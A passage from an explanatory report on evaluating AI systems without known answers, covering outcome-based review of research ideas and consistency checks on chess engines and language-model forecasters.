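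Reviewers of the original proposals had to guess whether the methods would work, and some wrote that their scores assumed good results. Carrying out the ideas also exposed practical faults. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another planned to have native speakers judge a model's answers, which one reviewer had found exciting. The researcher carrying out that idea used a model as the judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the choice. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

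The early scores also predicted poorly which individual ideas would succeed. For overall quality, the correlation between early and later scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.4, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Inconsistency among reviewers would also have lowered the correlations.

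Si and colleagues still relied on expert opinion, but the reviewers could see experimental results. The researchers spent about 4,400 hours on the projects that produced those results, while writing all 181 reviews took only about 160 hours. The method is also hard to use for judging a single idea, because a good idea can fail if it is carried out badly. Random assignment makes this less of a problem when comparing two groups of ideas.

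### Consistency checks

When a question has no known answer and no outcome to observe for years, an evaluator can still check whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the World Cup. To be consistent, the system must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, though the check can't show which.

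The expert's job is to write rules that correct answers must satisfy, which can be far easier than answering the questions. In chess, for example, if someone swaps White's and Black's pieces and also whose turn it is, the player to move should have the same chance of winning as before. An amateur can check whether a chess program follows this rule, even though the best programs play much better than any human.

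Fluri and colleagues tested whether the chess program Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions consistently. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating should barely change after the program's own recommended move, but in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%) it changed by more than 0.5, a serious error. In one of these, the program recommended a move for Black and then lowered its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero. On another check, a search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

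Language models did much worse on forecasts. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On questions linked by Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events, 59% of its answers were seriously inconsistent. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it to the same suspects when the researchers gave them worse criminal records.

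A system can pass these consistency checks and still be useless. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, gives the same answer however someone words the question, and satisfies Bayes' rule. Failing a check is therefore stronger evidence against a system than passing one is for it.

The consistency of a model's answers may help to predict their accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024) tested a range of AI forecasters on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. On some checks, such as those involving conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. Other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy. The models ranged from small ones to the best of 2024, so the high correlations don't show that the checks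 could distinguish between two similar forecasters.

Forcing a system to be consistent doesn't seem to make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they were more consistent. It improved on the checks it was adjusted for but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious inconsistencies between answers to opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but inconsistencies between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%. Evaluators who use consistency as a sign of accuracy should therefore keep some checks secret from the system's developers.
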